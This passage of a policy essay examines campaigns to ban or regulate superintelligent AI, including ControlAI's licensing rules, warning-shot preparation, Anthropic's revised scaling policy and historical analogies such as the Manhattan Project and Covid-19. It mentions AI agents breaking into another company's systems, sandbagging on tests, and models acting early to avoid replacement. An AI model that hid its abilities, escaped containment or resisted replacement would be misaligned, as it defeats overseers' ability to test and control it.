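|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers who train a model with more than 10^25 operations | A plan for reducing risks, including how to shut the system down |
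| Compute | Cloud companies and data centers that can perform more than 10^17 operations a second | Tracking the hardware and checking who the customers are |
| Application | Developers who build something on a licensed model | Changes must stay within the safety rules; approval is automatic if they add no significant ability |

These rules are looser than MIRI's. The training threshold is ten times MIRI's ceiling, and a developer may cross it with the regulator's permission. A new model the size of DeepSeek-R1 falls between the two limits, so MIRI would ban it, while ControlAI's regulator would not require a training license.

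The compute license makes the training license easier to enforce. A data center just under 10^17 operations a second has the power of about 50 H100 chips, at the speed MIRI's draft assumes. It would have to run continuously for 10^25 / 10^17 = 10^8 seconds, or a little over three years, to reach the training threshold. Few developers would wait that long, so a regulator that watched the licensed data centers would see most large runs, even without an application. A developer could still try to divide a run among many small sites.

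Better algorithms would weaken the training threshold every year, just as they would weaken MIRI's cap. ControlAI would address this by letting an AI Safety Board change the thresholds and by applying some prohibitions to models of any size.

There are four of these prohibitions. AI systems may not surpass human intelligence at general tasks. Nobody may develop or deploy an AI without a safety case, a robust argument that the system will not use the abilities that worry the regulator. An AI must not be able to escape the environment its developers keep it in, and the regulator can forbid access to outside networks even where the developer has authorized it. AI systems may not improve or develop other AI systems. A developer who broke these rules could lose its licenses, have its systems deleted and face prosecution, and the Board could order any model shut down.

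The last prohibition would probably meet the most resistance. Programmers at AI companies already use AI to write code, so a strict reading would forbid much of their daily work. A looser reading that allowed this work might also allow an intelligence explosion. The brief focuses especially on AI systems that humans did not write directly, but that describes every modern language model, because training produces them.

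The bill that ControlAI drafted for the British Parliament in 2026 defines superintelligence by the harm it could do, not by comparison with human intelligence. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the definition covers AI that can seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities. A court could easily apply this to a system that had already taken over a police network, but would find it much harder to apply to a model that a company planned to train next month. The bill therefore also provides for monitoring and restricting "precursors", the resources that could contribute materially to superintelligence.

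### Why ControlAI blames silence

The Direct Institutional Plan is the campaign for these measures. Campaigners first write policies against superintelligence, then explain the danger to every relevant person in the democratic process and ask each to take a public position. They approach ministers, civil servants and journalists as well as legislators. ControlAI has drafted bills for Britain and the United States and publishes its method so that people elsewhere can copy it.

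ControlAI thinks politicians have failed to act mainly because nobody has told them plainly what AI researchers fear. It calls the risk of extinction an "open secret" that scientists and executives have kept for over a decade. ControlAI's *Designing the DIP* says many of those who knew spoke frankly to one another but played the danger down to governments. One of its examples is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential paper whose writers included Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic. The paper covers accidents but doesn't mention extinction, which Amodei had discussed in less public settings.

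A technical paper for machine-learning researchers is weak evidence of concealment. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, lgonza's 2026 assessment on the EA Forum, provides better evidence. When ControlAI's campaign began, only one sitting legislator anywhere in the world, the US representative Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction from AI. By then the heads of leading AI companies had publicly called the risk a global priority. Any politician who looked could have found their warning, but few seem to have taken it in.

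ControlAI also does not rely on better evidence of danger. Organizations such as METR, which tests AI models, hope to detect dangerous behavior and report it to a government or company that will act. ControlAI objects that nothing would stop the company from ignoring the report, and concludes that "detection without enforcement is insufficient". A warning shot would not be enough either, because even if an accident frightens a minister, someone still has to write a law and persuade her that it suits the problem.

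The think-tank head who complained that policymakers were worried about the wrong risks has a similar diagnosis. In that account, political will depends largely on the beliefs of 100 to 1,000 people, many of whom have never had a serious conversation about superintelligence. A crisis would do little good unless these people already knew enough to understand it. For example, an official who had never considered that AI might escape human control could respond to a break-in by AI agents by ordering stronger passwords.

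ControlAI wants to reach many more people than that. It criticizes plans that place trusted experts in influential jobs, because there are few such jobs, allied groups end up competing for them, and the public has no say. A public campaign can always grow by briefing another legislator or opening in another country. But a thousand briefed legislators may matter less than one finance minister, particularly where the government controls most of the legislative timetable.

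### What the campaign has achieved

ControlAI started with no contacts in Parliament. In less than three months, more than 20 British parliamentarians, over a third of those it had briefed, had publicly supported its campaign. By December 2025 more than 100 had done so, according to TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls*, which cites The Guardian.

The assessment by lgonza counts 125 supporters on May 5, 2026, after more than 160 meetings. Of these, 93 were in Westminster, split almost equally between the elected House of Commons and the appointed House of Lords, and 32 were in the devolved legislatures. About three employees did the work. The assessment relies heavily on ControlAI's own data, and its two writers belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded. They disclose this and let ControlAI comment on a draft.

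Among politicians who did not already support the campaign, about 48.5 percent signed after a meeting. That is impressive for an unfamiliar subject, and it supports ControlAI's view that ignorance is a large part of the problem. But politicians who agree to meet campaigners are probably more sympathetic than those who decline, so the next hundred may be harder to persuade.

Emails from the public have worked less well so far. ControlAI has a mailing list of more than 200,000 people, about a quarter of them British. The British subscribers sent over 10,000 emails, which won an estimated five to ten signatures.

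The campaign is younger in other countries. In Canada, one employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, which led to several parliamentary hearings on superintelligence. In the United States, slightly more than one full-time employee briefed 18 members of Congress and staff at over 90 congressional offices in a similar period. Many of those briefed in the United States may have disagreed.

By May 2026, the campaign in Britain had also led to two debates in the House of Lords, and a committee had approved a third, for MPs. That March, a group of MPs from three parties proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister shut down data centers in an AI emergency. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who later introduced the ban, drafted the amendment with ControlAI's help. In July, Luciana Berger was leading the push in the House of Lords, according to *Should AI be formally recognized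 as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026).

### Signatures and votes

The statement the 125 parliamentarians signed says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and asks Britain to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". It does not call for a ban, so an MP who wanted only compulsory safety tests could sign it. If about half of the 93 Westminster supporters were MPs, they made up roughly 7 percent of the 650 members of the House of Commons.

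In a letter of September 11, 2026, over 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, urged Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence and to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

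Sobel had introduced the bill three days earlier under the Ten Minute Rule, which allows an ordinary MP to make a short speech for a new law. Its second reading, when MPs debate the principle of a bill, is due on November 13. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that such bills usually have little chance without the government's support, and members often propose them to draw attention to an issue.

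The American bill had made even less progress. In early September, Senator Bernie Sanders's office had not yet introduced it but expected to within weeks. The bill, on which ControlAI advised, would ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI research until the country has new safety rules. Mynet's Turkish report *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi* says neither bill is likely to pass. Sanders is an independent, his partner in the House is a Democrat, and Republicans control a Congress that is unlikely to defy the White House on AI. Neither bill had become law by early October 2026.

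One reason the signatures have not led to a law is that ControlAI mostly talks to politicians who do not run the government. From the last quarter of 2024 to the end of 2025, British ministers held at least 530 documented meetings on AI with companies and other supporters of the industry, and about one with ControlAI. lgonza acknowledges that the comparison is unequal because ControlAI was aiming at backbenchers. Still, it suggests that the ministers who could adopt a bill were hearing a very different case from ControlAI's.

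An older British campaign shows that signatures can lead to a law. In May 2005 the environmental group Friends of the Earth launched the Big Ask, a campaign for legally binding cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and 412 MPs, or 64 percent, signed a parliamentary motion in support. The government announced a climate bill 18 months after the launch, and it became law in November 2008. No single disaster prompted the law, and no other country had one like it at the time. But most politicians already accepted that climate change was real, and Friends of the Earth had at least 120 employees and a coalition of more than 100 organizations.

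Other campaigns are less encouraging. Zero Hour was still campaigning for a further climate and nature law after about five and a half years, with the support of 246 parliamentarians, nearly twice as many as ControlAI had. The Conservative Environment Network shrank from over 130 MPs to 49 after the 2024 election, when many Conservatives lost their seats. ControlAI's supporters come from several parties, so one election should do it less damage.

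### Whether the plan depends on an incident

The executive summary of *A Narrow Path* says that countries should adopt the first measures immediately, and it does not mention an incident that must happen before governments act. *The Direct Institutional Plan* does not mention one either. The policy brief mentions an AI that escapes its developers' control, but as something the regulator would forbid and punish.

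ControlAI still uses incidents when they happen. After the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September, ControlAI's founder, Miotti, called the public outcry "a prime opportunity" to start prohibiting superintelligence. Mynet's report credits the break-in with making legislators more aware of the danger. Speakers can also warn of future disasters. The day before Sobel introduced his bill, the computer scientist Stuart Russell told a small audience in Westminster, including some MPs, that a Chernobyl-scale disaster was a serious possibility. He called that the best outcome to expect if AI development continued unregulated.

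Before the break-in, ControlAI had already won more than 100 supporters, two debates and Sobel's help with the shutdown amendment. It had also prepared a full draft bill with parliamentary lawyers and presented it to the prime minister's office, according to its *Campaign Statement*. After the break-in, it gained an MP willing to propose an outright ban and dozens of colleagues willing to endorse one. The incident may have turned support for regulation into support for a ban, or it may only have hastened a request that ControlAI was going to make anyway, since its plan had included a ban from the start.

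The break-in also helped people with milder proposals. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for "pacing" AI development, and Miotti complained that a slower route to superintelligence would not remove the threat. A legislator frightened by the break-in could support pacing and feel she had responded. ControlAI therefore has to persuade people that its own remedy is necessary, even when an incident has convinced them that something is wrong.

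### Two criticisms and some replies

In June 2025, Apart Research, which runs research contests on AI safety, invited people to find weaknesses in *A Narrow Path*. One entrant, Gideon Daniel Giftson T, reviewed its six policies and found "a lack of planning for black-swan events", meaning unforeseen events with enormous consequences. According to the summary of his entry in Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path*, he also found the definitions vague, the rules on AI abilities technically unsound, and the incentives for states to sign the treaty too weak. He proposed oversight of AI chips from manufacture onward and a moratorium on general AI until tools for analyzing it catch up. He admitted that even with these changes the plan could not guarantee 20 years without superintelligence.

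ControlAI's regulator would have some ways to deal with surprises. Developers would have to submit shutdown procedures before training a large model, and the Board could switch off a model that behaved in ways no rule had anticipated. A reviewer credited the entry with pointing out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Such a model might get a license by hiding its real abilities, and the power to shut it down later would then be essential.

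These answers work only after a government has created the regulator. If a dangerous system escaped in 2027 and Parliament had passed nothing, ControlAI could offer ministers a draft bill and a list of sympathetic MPs, but no inspectors or legal powers. The shutdown amendment of March 2026 was an attempt to close this gap with a power that ministers could use without the licensing system. The criticism is therefore right about the original plan but weaker against the later campaign.

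A different criticism is that support won without a crisis is shallow. An MP risks almost nothing by endorsing a statement about a distant danger. That support may disappear when the government asks MPs to vote against a bill, or when a company threatens to build its next data center in another country. The same assessment that praises ControlAI's speed also cites the 81 Conservative MPs who defied their party's instructions in October 2011 and voted for a referendum on membership of the European Union. Nobody has yet had to take such a risk to support ControlAI.

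ControlAI can reply that its supporters have gradually made larger commitments. Eleven MPs sponsored the shutdown amendment, and members of the governing party signed a letter asking their own prime minister to change his policy. It can also reply that even shallow supporters can be valuable in a crisis, because they already have an explanation of what happened and a proposal to consider. The second reply is convincing, but it means that persuasion is partly a way to prepare for an incident. If signatures turn into votes only after something goes wrong, the campaign depends on an incident more than its published plan suggests.

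China poses a separate problem because the Direct Institutional Plan works through elections, free newspapers and legislators who can defy a government, and Beijing has no comparable independent politicians to brief. Miotti responds that an American ban should come with a policy of preventing superintelligence everywhere, beginning with agreements between the United States and individual countries. Persuaded American legislators could push their government to negotiate, but Chinese leaders would have to want a ban for their own reasons.

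### If neither persuasion nor a shock is enough

The Direct Institutional Plan has no separate program for failure. If legislators refuse, it calls for more campaigning, aimed at other legislators, other branches of government and other countries. If MPs reject Sobel's bill, ControlAI can return with more supporters after the next election or concentrate on Canada. ControlAI considers this a strength, since it can always use more people and money. But it also means that no result would show the campaigners that the method had failed, and they believe superintelligence may be only a few years away.

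A British licensing law would give regulators experience and might serve as a model abroad, but it would not stop an American or Chinese company. Miotti himself says that a national law does not solve the problem of superintelligence built elsewhere. The British shutdown amendment would work like MIRI's off switch, but only for data centers and AI systems in one country. ControlAI judges other groups' plans by whether they would solve the whole problem if they succeeded, and by that test its own plan needs an international ban.

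## Measures drafted in advance for use after an incident

ControlAI wants legislators to pass its bills now. Other writers think drastic measures are impossible today but could suddenly become possible once something frightens the people in charge. They think the most useful work in the meantime is preparing those measures.

### Why there might be a chance to use them

This strategy works only if an alarming event happens and people survive it. Early writers on the danger of AI, especially Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, expected AI to seem safe until it took over, so there would be no such event to prepare for. *Preparing for a warning shot*, an essay posted on the EA Forum before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, gives several reasons to think that an AI might try something and fail.

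Companies often retrain and replace their models. A model with its own goals may expect its replacement to have different ones, and it may be replaced before it is strong enough to take over. It might therefore act early and clumsily, for example by seizing a laboratory's computers. But a model that is confident of passing its goals to its successor, like Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, can wait.

AI abilities are also uneven. A model might write excellent attack software and still misjudge how quickly a bank would freeze the account it was using. If progress slows or stalls, there could be years in which AI can do serious damage but cannot win.

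The essay claims only that the chance of a warning shot is "non-trivial" and perhaps higher than earlier discussions implied, and its reasons support that claim. But the public also has to hear about the failure. If engineers caught a model taking over computers inside their own company, they might describe the case in an appendix to a safety report that few legislators would read. The July break-in was harder to hide because it hit another company, and a reader who found the essay afterward thought the break-in was the kind of event it described.

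The essay also argues that after an incident, campaigners no longer have to ask governments to act on a forecast. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, once wrote that support for much stronger regulation would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger". An incident might satisfy someone who takes that position, but more forecasts will not.

Warning shots require preparation because they don't reliably lead to good policy. The author expects them to be ambiguous, so the response could go either way, and thinks preparation can make the most difference in such cases. People who decide beforehand what would alarm them also find it harder to explain it away later.

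### Plans for the first days

*You, yes you, need a February 2020 checklist for AI policy*, a memo written for an event in early 2026, discusses what campaigners should do when the shock comes. Its author argues that policymakers have no time to think in a crisis, so they apply whatever they already know. In the 2008 financial crisis, Ben Bernanke, then head of the US Federal Reserve, drew on years of academic work on the Great Depression. The author has asked people who expect extreme changes from AI within two or three years how they would use such a moment, and they usually say something like flying to Washington and talking to everyone they know there.

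The memo recommends that every AI organization guess the one to three most likely crises, write a detailed list of tasks for each, and update it twice a year. The organization can then work backward from the list to find what is missing. If one task is to get advice to the officials in the White House Situation Room, someone has to get to know their staff beforehand. The author admits not having finished such a plan, but has heard that this kind of planning helped some groups respond to the July break-in.

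Governments can also prepare legal texts. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, recommends "off-the-shelf" agreements so that leaders do not have to negotiate from scratch in a crisis. One precedent it cites is the amendment that added a phase-down of HFC refrigerants to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. American officials had a full draft years before it was politically possible to adopt it. MIRI's draft agreement could serve the same purpose, but diplomats would have a harder job with it, because the HFC amendment only extended a treaty that was already decades old.

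A shock may also take years to produce a law. A commenter on the checklist memo points out that the New Deal began three and a half years after the stock market crash of 1929. A draft treaty would go out of date in that time, because at MIRI's rate of threefold a year, its cap on training would have to be about 47 times lower to block the same models.

### Triggers written down in advance

Even with a plan ready, someone has to decide during a crisis when to use it. With an if-then commitment, a company makes that decision in advance. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, defined it in a paper quoted by commenters on his *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." If necessary, the company delays its work until they are. The trigger is a capability that the company finds in a test, so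 the commitment can take effect before anyone is hurt.

Anthropic published the first company policy of this kind in September 2023. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, the company would have to add stricter safeguards against misuse and theft, and would pause development and deployment if it could not add them in time. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI.

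The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, wants states to make the same kind of promise. In a 2024 essay in TIME, it proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty between at least the United States and China. Signatories would halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came "too close to loss of control". National AI safety institutes would decide when that point had come.

Signatories would give up little at first, because the essay placed all existing AI far below the danger level. Companies could even go on to build more general AI if they showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002 percent a year, or one in 50,000. That figure comes from the safety standard for nuclear reactors.

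*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) turned the proposal into a list of provisions. The institutes would set a training compute threshold and test models above it at intervals during development, with access to the models' inner workings. If the institutes "determine that a model poses unacceptable risk", the member states "should ensure its development is paused". The risk could come from loss of control, another malfunction or deliberate misuse. The treaty would ideally cover military models and has no exemption for an international laboratory.

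This trigger is narrower than the essay's because it stops a particular model, not all unsafe training in a country. If one company's model failed, the paper's wording would let its competitors carry on with theirs. The Observatory's announcement, *New AI safety treaty paper out*, still calls the treaty a proposal "to pause AI".

The wording also leaves a gap when an institute is unsure about a model. Scholefield and colleagues want the institutes to be "convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk", but the pause follows only if they find that it does. An institute could easily be unsure, since the British institute, according to the paper, has said that tests cannot yet certify a system as safe. The institutes might therefore be unable to either clear or stop most models above the threshold.

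### What happened to Anthropic's pledge

In May 2025, Anthropic activated its next level of safeguards under a trigger it had written in advance. The evidence was unclear, but the company could no longer make a good case that its models posed little risk of helping people make chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards include filters that block dangerous questions and answers, and Anthropic (2026) reports that activating them was feasible at a reasonable cost.

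The pledge to pause was much more expensive, and Anthropic dropped it on February 24, 2026, in the third version of its policy. It wanted to make the change before its models reached the higher levels, so nobody found out whether it would have paused. The company kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also began publishing safety goals that it calls nonbinding. Many stricter measures became recommendations for the whole industry.

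One reason for the change was that Anthropic found it harder than expected to tell whether its models had crossed the thresholds. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer make a strong argument that the risk is low, but the results do not show that the risk is high. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal to settle such questions with a randomized trial of whether AI helps non-experts make a bioweapon. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory study, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

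Karnofsky adds in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the pledge distorted the company's judgment. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop while its rivals continued, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant abilities, though he does not think the company made unreasonable decisions. The higher levels were also generally understood to require protection against theft by hostile states, which he thinks Anthropic could not achieve in time without a pause that might last years.

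Competition was the other main reason. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Since October 2024, the old policy had already let Anthropic loosen its restrictions if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. The 2023 version had allowed this only in an extreme emergency.

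Many people had not understood the pledge that way. A commenter on Karnofsky's post recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance, and objects that a company isn't committed to anything if it can rewrite the commitment at any time. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists a promise not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous among the commitments Anthropic abandoned. Karnofsky accepts that the company gave the wrong impression, but says he never expected companies to stop on their own and always hoped their policies would lead to regulation.

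Williams and Freund are fairly sympathetic to the change, because they prefer an honest policy to a pledge that Anthropic would probably have broken. But they think it makes the company more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that competitors may use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They also think a pause by Anthropic would have shown that it took the danger seriously, and might have moved others to act.

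Karnofsky thinks that without convincing evidence of danger, people would probably see a unilateral pause as crying wolf, and some competitors would see it as an opportunity. When OpenAI stopped some of its training in 2026, one reader of the checklist memo declared that the time to act had come. But that reader was already worried about AI, and the announcement alone might not have persuaded a senator.

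The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions by July 8. Frequent revision is reasonable for a safety manual in a fast-moving field, but it makes the document a poor place for a promise that others are supposed to rely on.

### Whether states would keep such a promise better

A treaty would solve the problem Anthropic complained about most, because its rivals would have to stop too. It would not make the tests clearer, and it could recreate the pressure Karnofsky describes. Scholefield and colleagues note that institutes may be able to examine only models developed in their own countries, at least where tests need deep access and security clearance, so they would have to accept one another's results. An American institute would then decide whether to stop the leading American company while the White House watched a Chinese rival catch up.

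The trigger also can't work until the treaty exists. Scholefield and colleagues concede that people may respond only after concrete harm, so they want laws requiring companies to report incidents, since the reports could build support for the treaty. Their plan may therefore need one warning that persuades governments to sign and a later finding that makes them stop. Incident reports, security audits and checks on cloud companies' customers would still be useful if no government signed.

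### How preparation could go wrong

The most obvious worry is that people who prepare for a disaster will start to wait for one. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* reports that allies often say "we just have to hope for warning shots", and argues against hoping for what safety work is meant to prevent. People may also exaggerate small incidents. A commenter on *Preparing for a warning shot* thinks campaigners can raise only so many alarms before the public stops listening. The essay itself acknowledges some of these concerns and says that anyone preparing for warning shots should explicitly discourage manufacturing them.

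The checklist memo responds that campaigners can press for laws now while they prepare for something worse. ControlAI does both, so the two are compatible. Doing both is harder for a small organization, which has to choose whether its lawyer spends the month on a bill for this session or on one for an emergency that may never happen.

Another danger is that governments will choose the easiest measure available. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* observes that governments often respond to a crisis by adopting policies that are ready and seem easy. One commenter on the checklist memo imagines a wave of attacks after someone releases a free model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos, but does not know how governments would respond. Another reader replies that officials would probably treat this as a security problem and discourage or ban open models, especially Chinese ones, which would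 draw attention away from misalignment. *Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy* warns of the opposite danger, that a shock could empower a faction with extreme ideas that then carries them out badly.

Both fears are reasons to prepare more carefully. A president with a finished text and a list of inspectors can choose a stricter measure than one with only a slogan. A finished draft makes a treaty quicker to sign, but it doesn't reduce the cost to the companies that must stop, and a weaker measure will always cost them less.

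The most serious objection is that the event may come too late or nobody will recognize it. Leicht argues in *Against Wake-Up Calls* that good safeguards may stop amateurs, so that the first serious harm comes from a determined group able to do enormous damage. Until then there would be only near misses, few of which he expects to make national headlines. After an attack, investigators might take months to discover that the attackers had used AI, and by then governments would have ordered better firewalls and turned to other issues.

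Leicht also thinks the first shock matters most, because politicians will take positions then that later events may not change. If the first shock is a stock market panic caused by a faked video, the debate could settle around faked videos. He recommends more work on quickly tracing harms back to AI, and alliances with unions and others whose issues might come up first. A campaigner who has worked with a union for years has some chance of being included in the discussions if the crisis is about jobs.

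*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* expresses doubt that a clear warning will come, but says any warning would help more if people started preparing now. Much of the preparation does not require predicting the crisis. An official who knows where the chips are and which model caused the damage can respond faster to a hacking wave or an escaped AI. If neither happens, officials still have records of which companies are training the largest models.

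## The atomic bomb, Covid-19 and 11 September as evidence of how governments respond to shocks

People who draft measures for a crisis assume that a crisis makes governments act. The plans mostly support this assumption with three cases from American history. Aschenbrenner uses the atomic bomb and Covid-19 to show that a government can seem inattentive and then act with enormous force. Yudkowsky and Soares use Covid-19 and the attacks of September 11, 2001 to show that a government can also ignore a warning or use it to justify something else.

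### The atomic bomb: two years of delay

*Situational Awareness* describes how a few physicists saw early that an atomic bomb was possible, experiments gradually convinced most of the others, and the government then started the Manhattan Project. Aschenbrenner admits that officials were slow, and says that the physicist Enrico Fermi got only $6,000 at first, that the Americans ignored a British report for months, and that the full-scale effort began in December 1941. His outline is right, but some of the details are wrong in ways that affect what the case shows about triggers.

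Physicists learned in January 1939 that uranium atoms can split and release energy. A group of mostly foreign-born scientists around Leo Szilard soon tried to interest the US government. In March they approached the Navy, which asked to be kept informed. Albert Einstein signed a letter dated August 2, but it did not reach President Franklin Roosevelt until October 11 because war had broken out in Europe. According to the FDR Library's *Found in the Archives*, Roosevelt told an aide, "This requires action." The Department of Energy says he acted because he would not risk Hitler being the only one with an atomic weapon. Roosevelt therefore feared a rival from the first day, and that fear led him to set up a committee.

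The committee met on October 21 and soon recommended buying graphite and uranium oxide for experiments. The first $6,000 came the following February. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's 1945 account of the project, records that the scientists had spent only about $3,200 of it by November 1940. By the committee's meeting in April 1940, Americans had heard that Germany had set aside a large part of a leading Berlin institute for uranium research. The members thought the work should go faster but made no definite recommendation, preferring to wait for a measurement from Columbia University. Aschenbrenner thinks that the discovery of Chinese spying could trigger a government project, but after the 1940 news of a rival's program, the US government did not respond that way for another year and a half.

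Aschenbrenner blames incompetent officials, and Szilard (1944), in *Proposed Conversation with Bush*, complained that administrators had crippled the work from the start. But many scientists also had doubts. In 1939 Fermi saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb". Only uranium-235, 0.7 percent of natural uranium, looked suitable for one, and a single machine of the kind then available would have needed 27,000 years to separate a gram. In May 1941 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences reported that a bomb was unlikely before 1945. A second review in July offered no assurance of immediate applications, so officials who hesitated that summer had expert opinion on their side.

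Two shocks in Europe changed how the US government organized science. In June 1940, with France about to fall, Roosevelt took less than ten minutes to approve a new research committee under Vannevar Bush, a science administrator. Six days after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, he put Bush in charge of a larger agency that reported directly to the president. But little of the new research money went to uranium. By November 1941 the government had approved 16 uranium projects together worth about $300,000, while one radar laboratory had a budget of several million dollars. Radar was much more likely to help in the war then under way.

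### What ended the delay

The turning point was a technical report that Bush received in draft in July 1941 from the MAUD Committee, the British group studying the bomb. It estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would make an enormous explosion, that existing aircraft could carry the weapon, and that it could be ready in about two years. The Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report* attributes the draft's influence to its actual plans, which came from scientists whom Bush and Roosevelt trusted. The draft also reminded them how long the Germans had been working. James Conant, Bush's deputy, had wanted to shelve uranium research until after the war, but in September he said, "If such a weapon is going to be made, we must do it first," according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History (2014).

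Aschenbrenner's dates for this report are doubtful. He writes that the British government concluded in March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable. Brown, in *The blast from an Atomic Bomb*, attributes that conclusion to one committee member, the physicist James Chadwick, in the spring of 1941. The museum also dates the report to March, but Smyth gives July 15 for the official version. The claim that Americans ignored the report is only partly true. Y-12's *Vannevar Bush and Ernest Lawrence* recounts that a British physicist visiting in August found that the chairman of the American uranium committee had not shown it to his members. But Bush and Conant had their own copy and were already having its conclusions checked.

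On October 9, 1941, Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt, who told him to move as fast as possible on research but to come back before producing anything. Roosevelt also limited discussion of policy to himself and five others. The physicist Cameron Reed notes that the official historians of the US Atomic Energy Commission date the basic decision to that meeting. The meeting took place almost exactly two years after Roosevelt heard about Einstein's letter and two months before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. In November a third Academy committee agreed that a bomb was feasible and estimated that separating enough uranium would cost $50 million to $100 million. Smyth says the committee had not been given the British review, so the two groups reached the same conclusion independently.

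Vannevar Bush's staff announced a larger, reorganized atomic program just before Pearl Harbor, and the attack made it much easier to fund. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History calls large-scale work a "foregone conclusion" from that point, but the large sums took another six months to a year to arrive.

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| February 1940 | $6,000 | Materials for the first experiments |
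| By November 1941 | About $300,000 | All 16 projects approved so far |
| December 1941 | $400,000 | One method of separating uranium |
| June 1942 | $85 million | Plan for separation plants and a reactor |
| December 1942 | $500 million | Full-scale plants, whose cost later passed $2 billion |

*The Manhattan Project*, an official history, concludes that "no single decision" created the project. This fits the record better than a sudden response to Pearl Harbor does. The British plan persuaded Roosevelt to find out whether a bomb could be built, and the Academy committee confirmed the plan's main conclusions a month later. The war made him willing to pay for factories. Pearl Harbor gave nobody new information about uranium. Because Roosevelt had kept the decision on production for himself, it is impossible to know whether he would have spent $500 million in peacetime.

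Fear of a German bomb motivated the atomic bomb project throughout, but it explains the direction of the work better than its timing, since it was as strong in 1939 as in 1941. It also turned out to be exaggerated, as Germany had decided against a full-scale bomb program by 1942. A rival's project can therefore motivate a government even if it is less advanced than officials believe.

The atomic bomb case supports Aschenbrenner well on one point, because a handful of officials committed the United States to a huge secret project on technical advice, without a public campaign and before any atomic disaster. He adds that Congress and even the vice president did not know about it. That is true of Harry Truman, who became vice president in 1945, but his predecessor, Henry Wallace, attended the October 1941 meeting. The case is weaker evidence that a government would do this in peacetime, because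 the country was at war when it spent the large sums.

The history of the atomic bomb also includes a small attempt at restraint, which Aschenbrenner does not discuss. In the spring of 1939, Szilard's group asked physicists to stop publishing on fission so that Germany could not use their results. Leading American and British physicists agreed, but the French physicist Frédéric Joliot refused, and publication continued for about another year. In 1940 American scientists set up a committee to review sensitive papers, and it worked very well, although cooperation was voluntary. The 1939 effort had needed everyone's consent, while the committee needed only that of one country's scientists, most of whom were about to start war work anyway.

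### Covid-19 as an emergency

Aschenbrenner recalls despairing in the last weeks of February 2020, when he expected hospitals to collapse and the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within a few weeks, he writes, the entire country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10 percent of GDP.

His figures are about right. President Trump signed the main relief law, the CARES Act, on March 27, 2020, two days after the Senate passed it by 96 votes to none. It cost about $2.2 trillion, roughly 10.3 percent of the $21.4 trillion or so that the American economy produced in 2019. The shutdown was slightly less complete than he says. California ordered its residents to stay home on March 19 and most states had followed by early April, but a few, including South Dakota, never did.

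When Trump signed the law, the official American death toll was still below 2,000. Congress was responding partly to the expected rise in deaths and to what had already happened in Italian hospitals. Of the three cases, this is the best evidence that governments can act on a trend before the worst arrives, as Aschenbrenner expects them to with AI.

Epidemic forecasts are unusually easy to believe, though. Covid-19 cases were doubling every few days, so a skeptical senator could check a forecast within the week. Forecasts of superintelligence are about something that has never happened, and evidence from another country would probably come too late. The relief law was also easy to vote for because it gave money to households and businesses that had lost income. A halt to AI development would impose losses on companies and investors, and none of the plans includes compensation on that scale.

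The strictest measures did not last, and every state had begun to reopen by late May 2020, about two months after the first order. Many people had accepted the restrictions because they expected them to end soon. The most successful part of the response sped up a technology. The federal government paid companies to develop vaccines and to manufacture them while testing was still under way, and the first reached the public that December. If an AI disaster led to a similar response, officials would pay for better defensive AI, an outcome Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

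### Covid-19 as a missed warning

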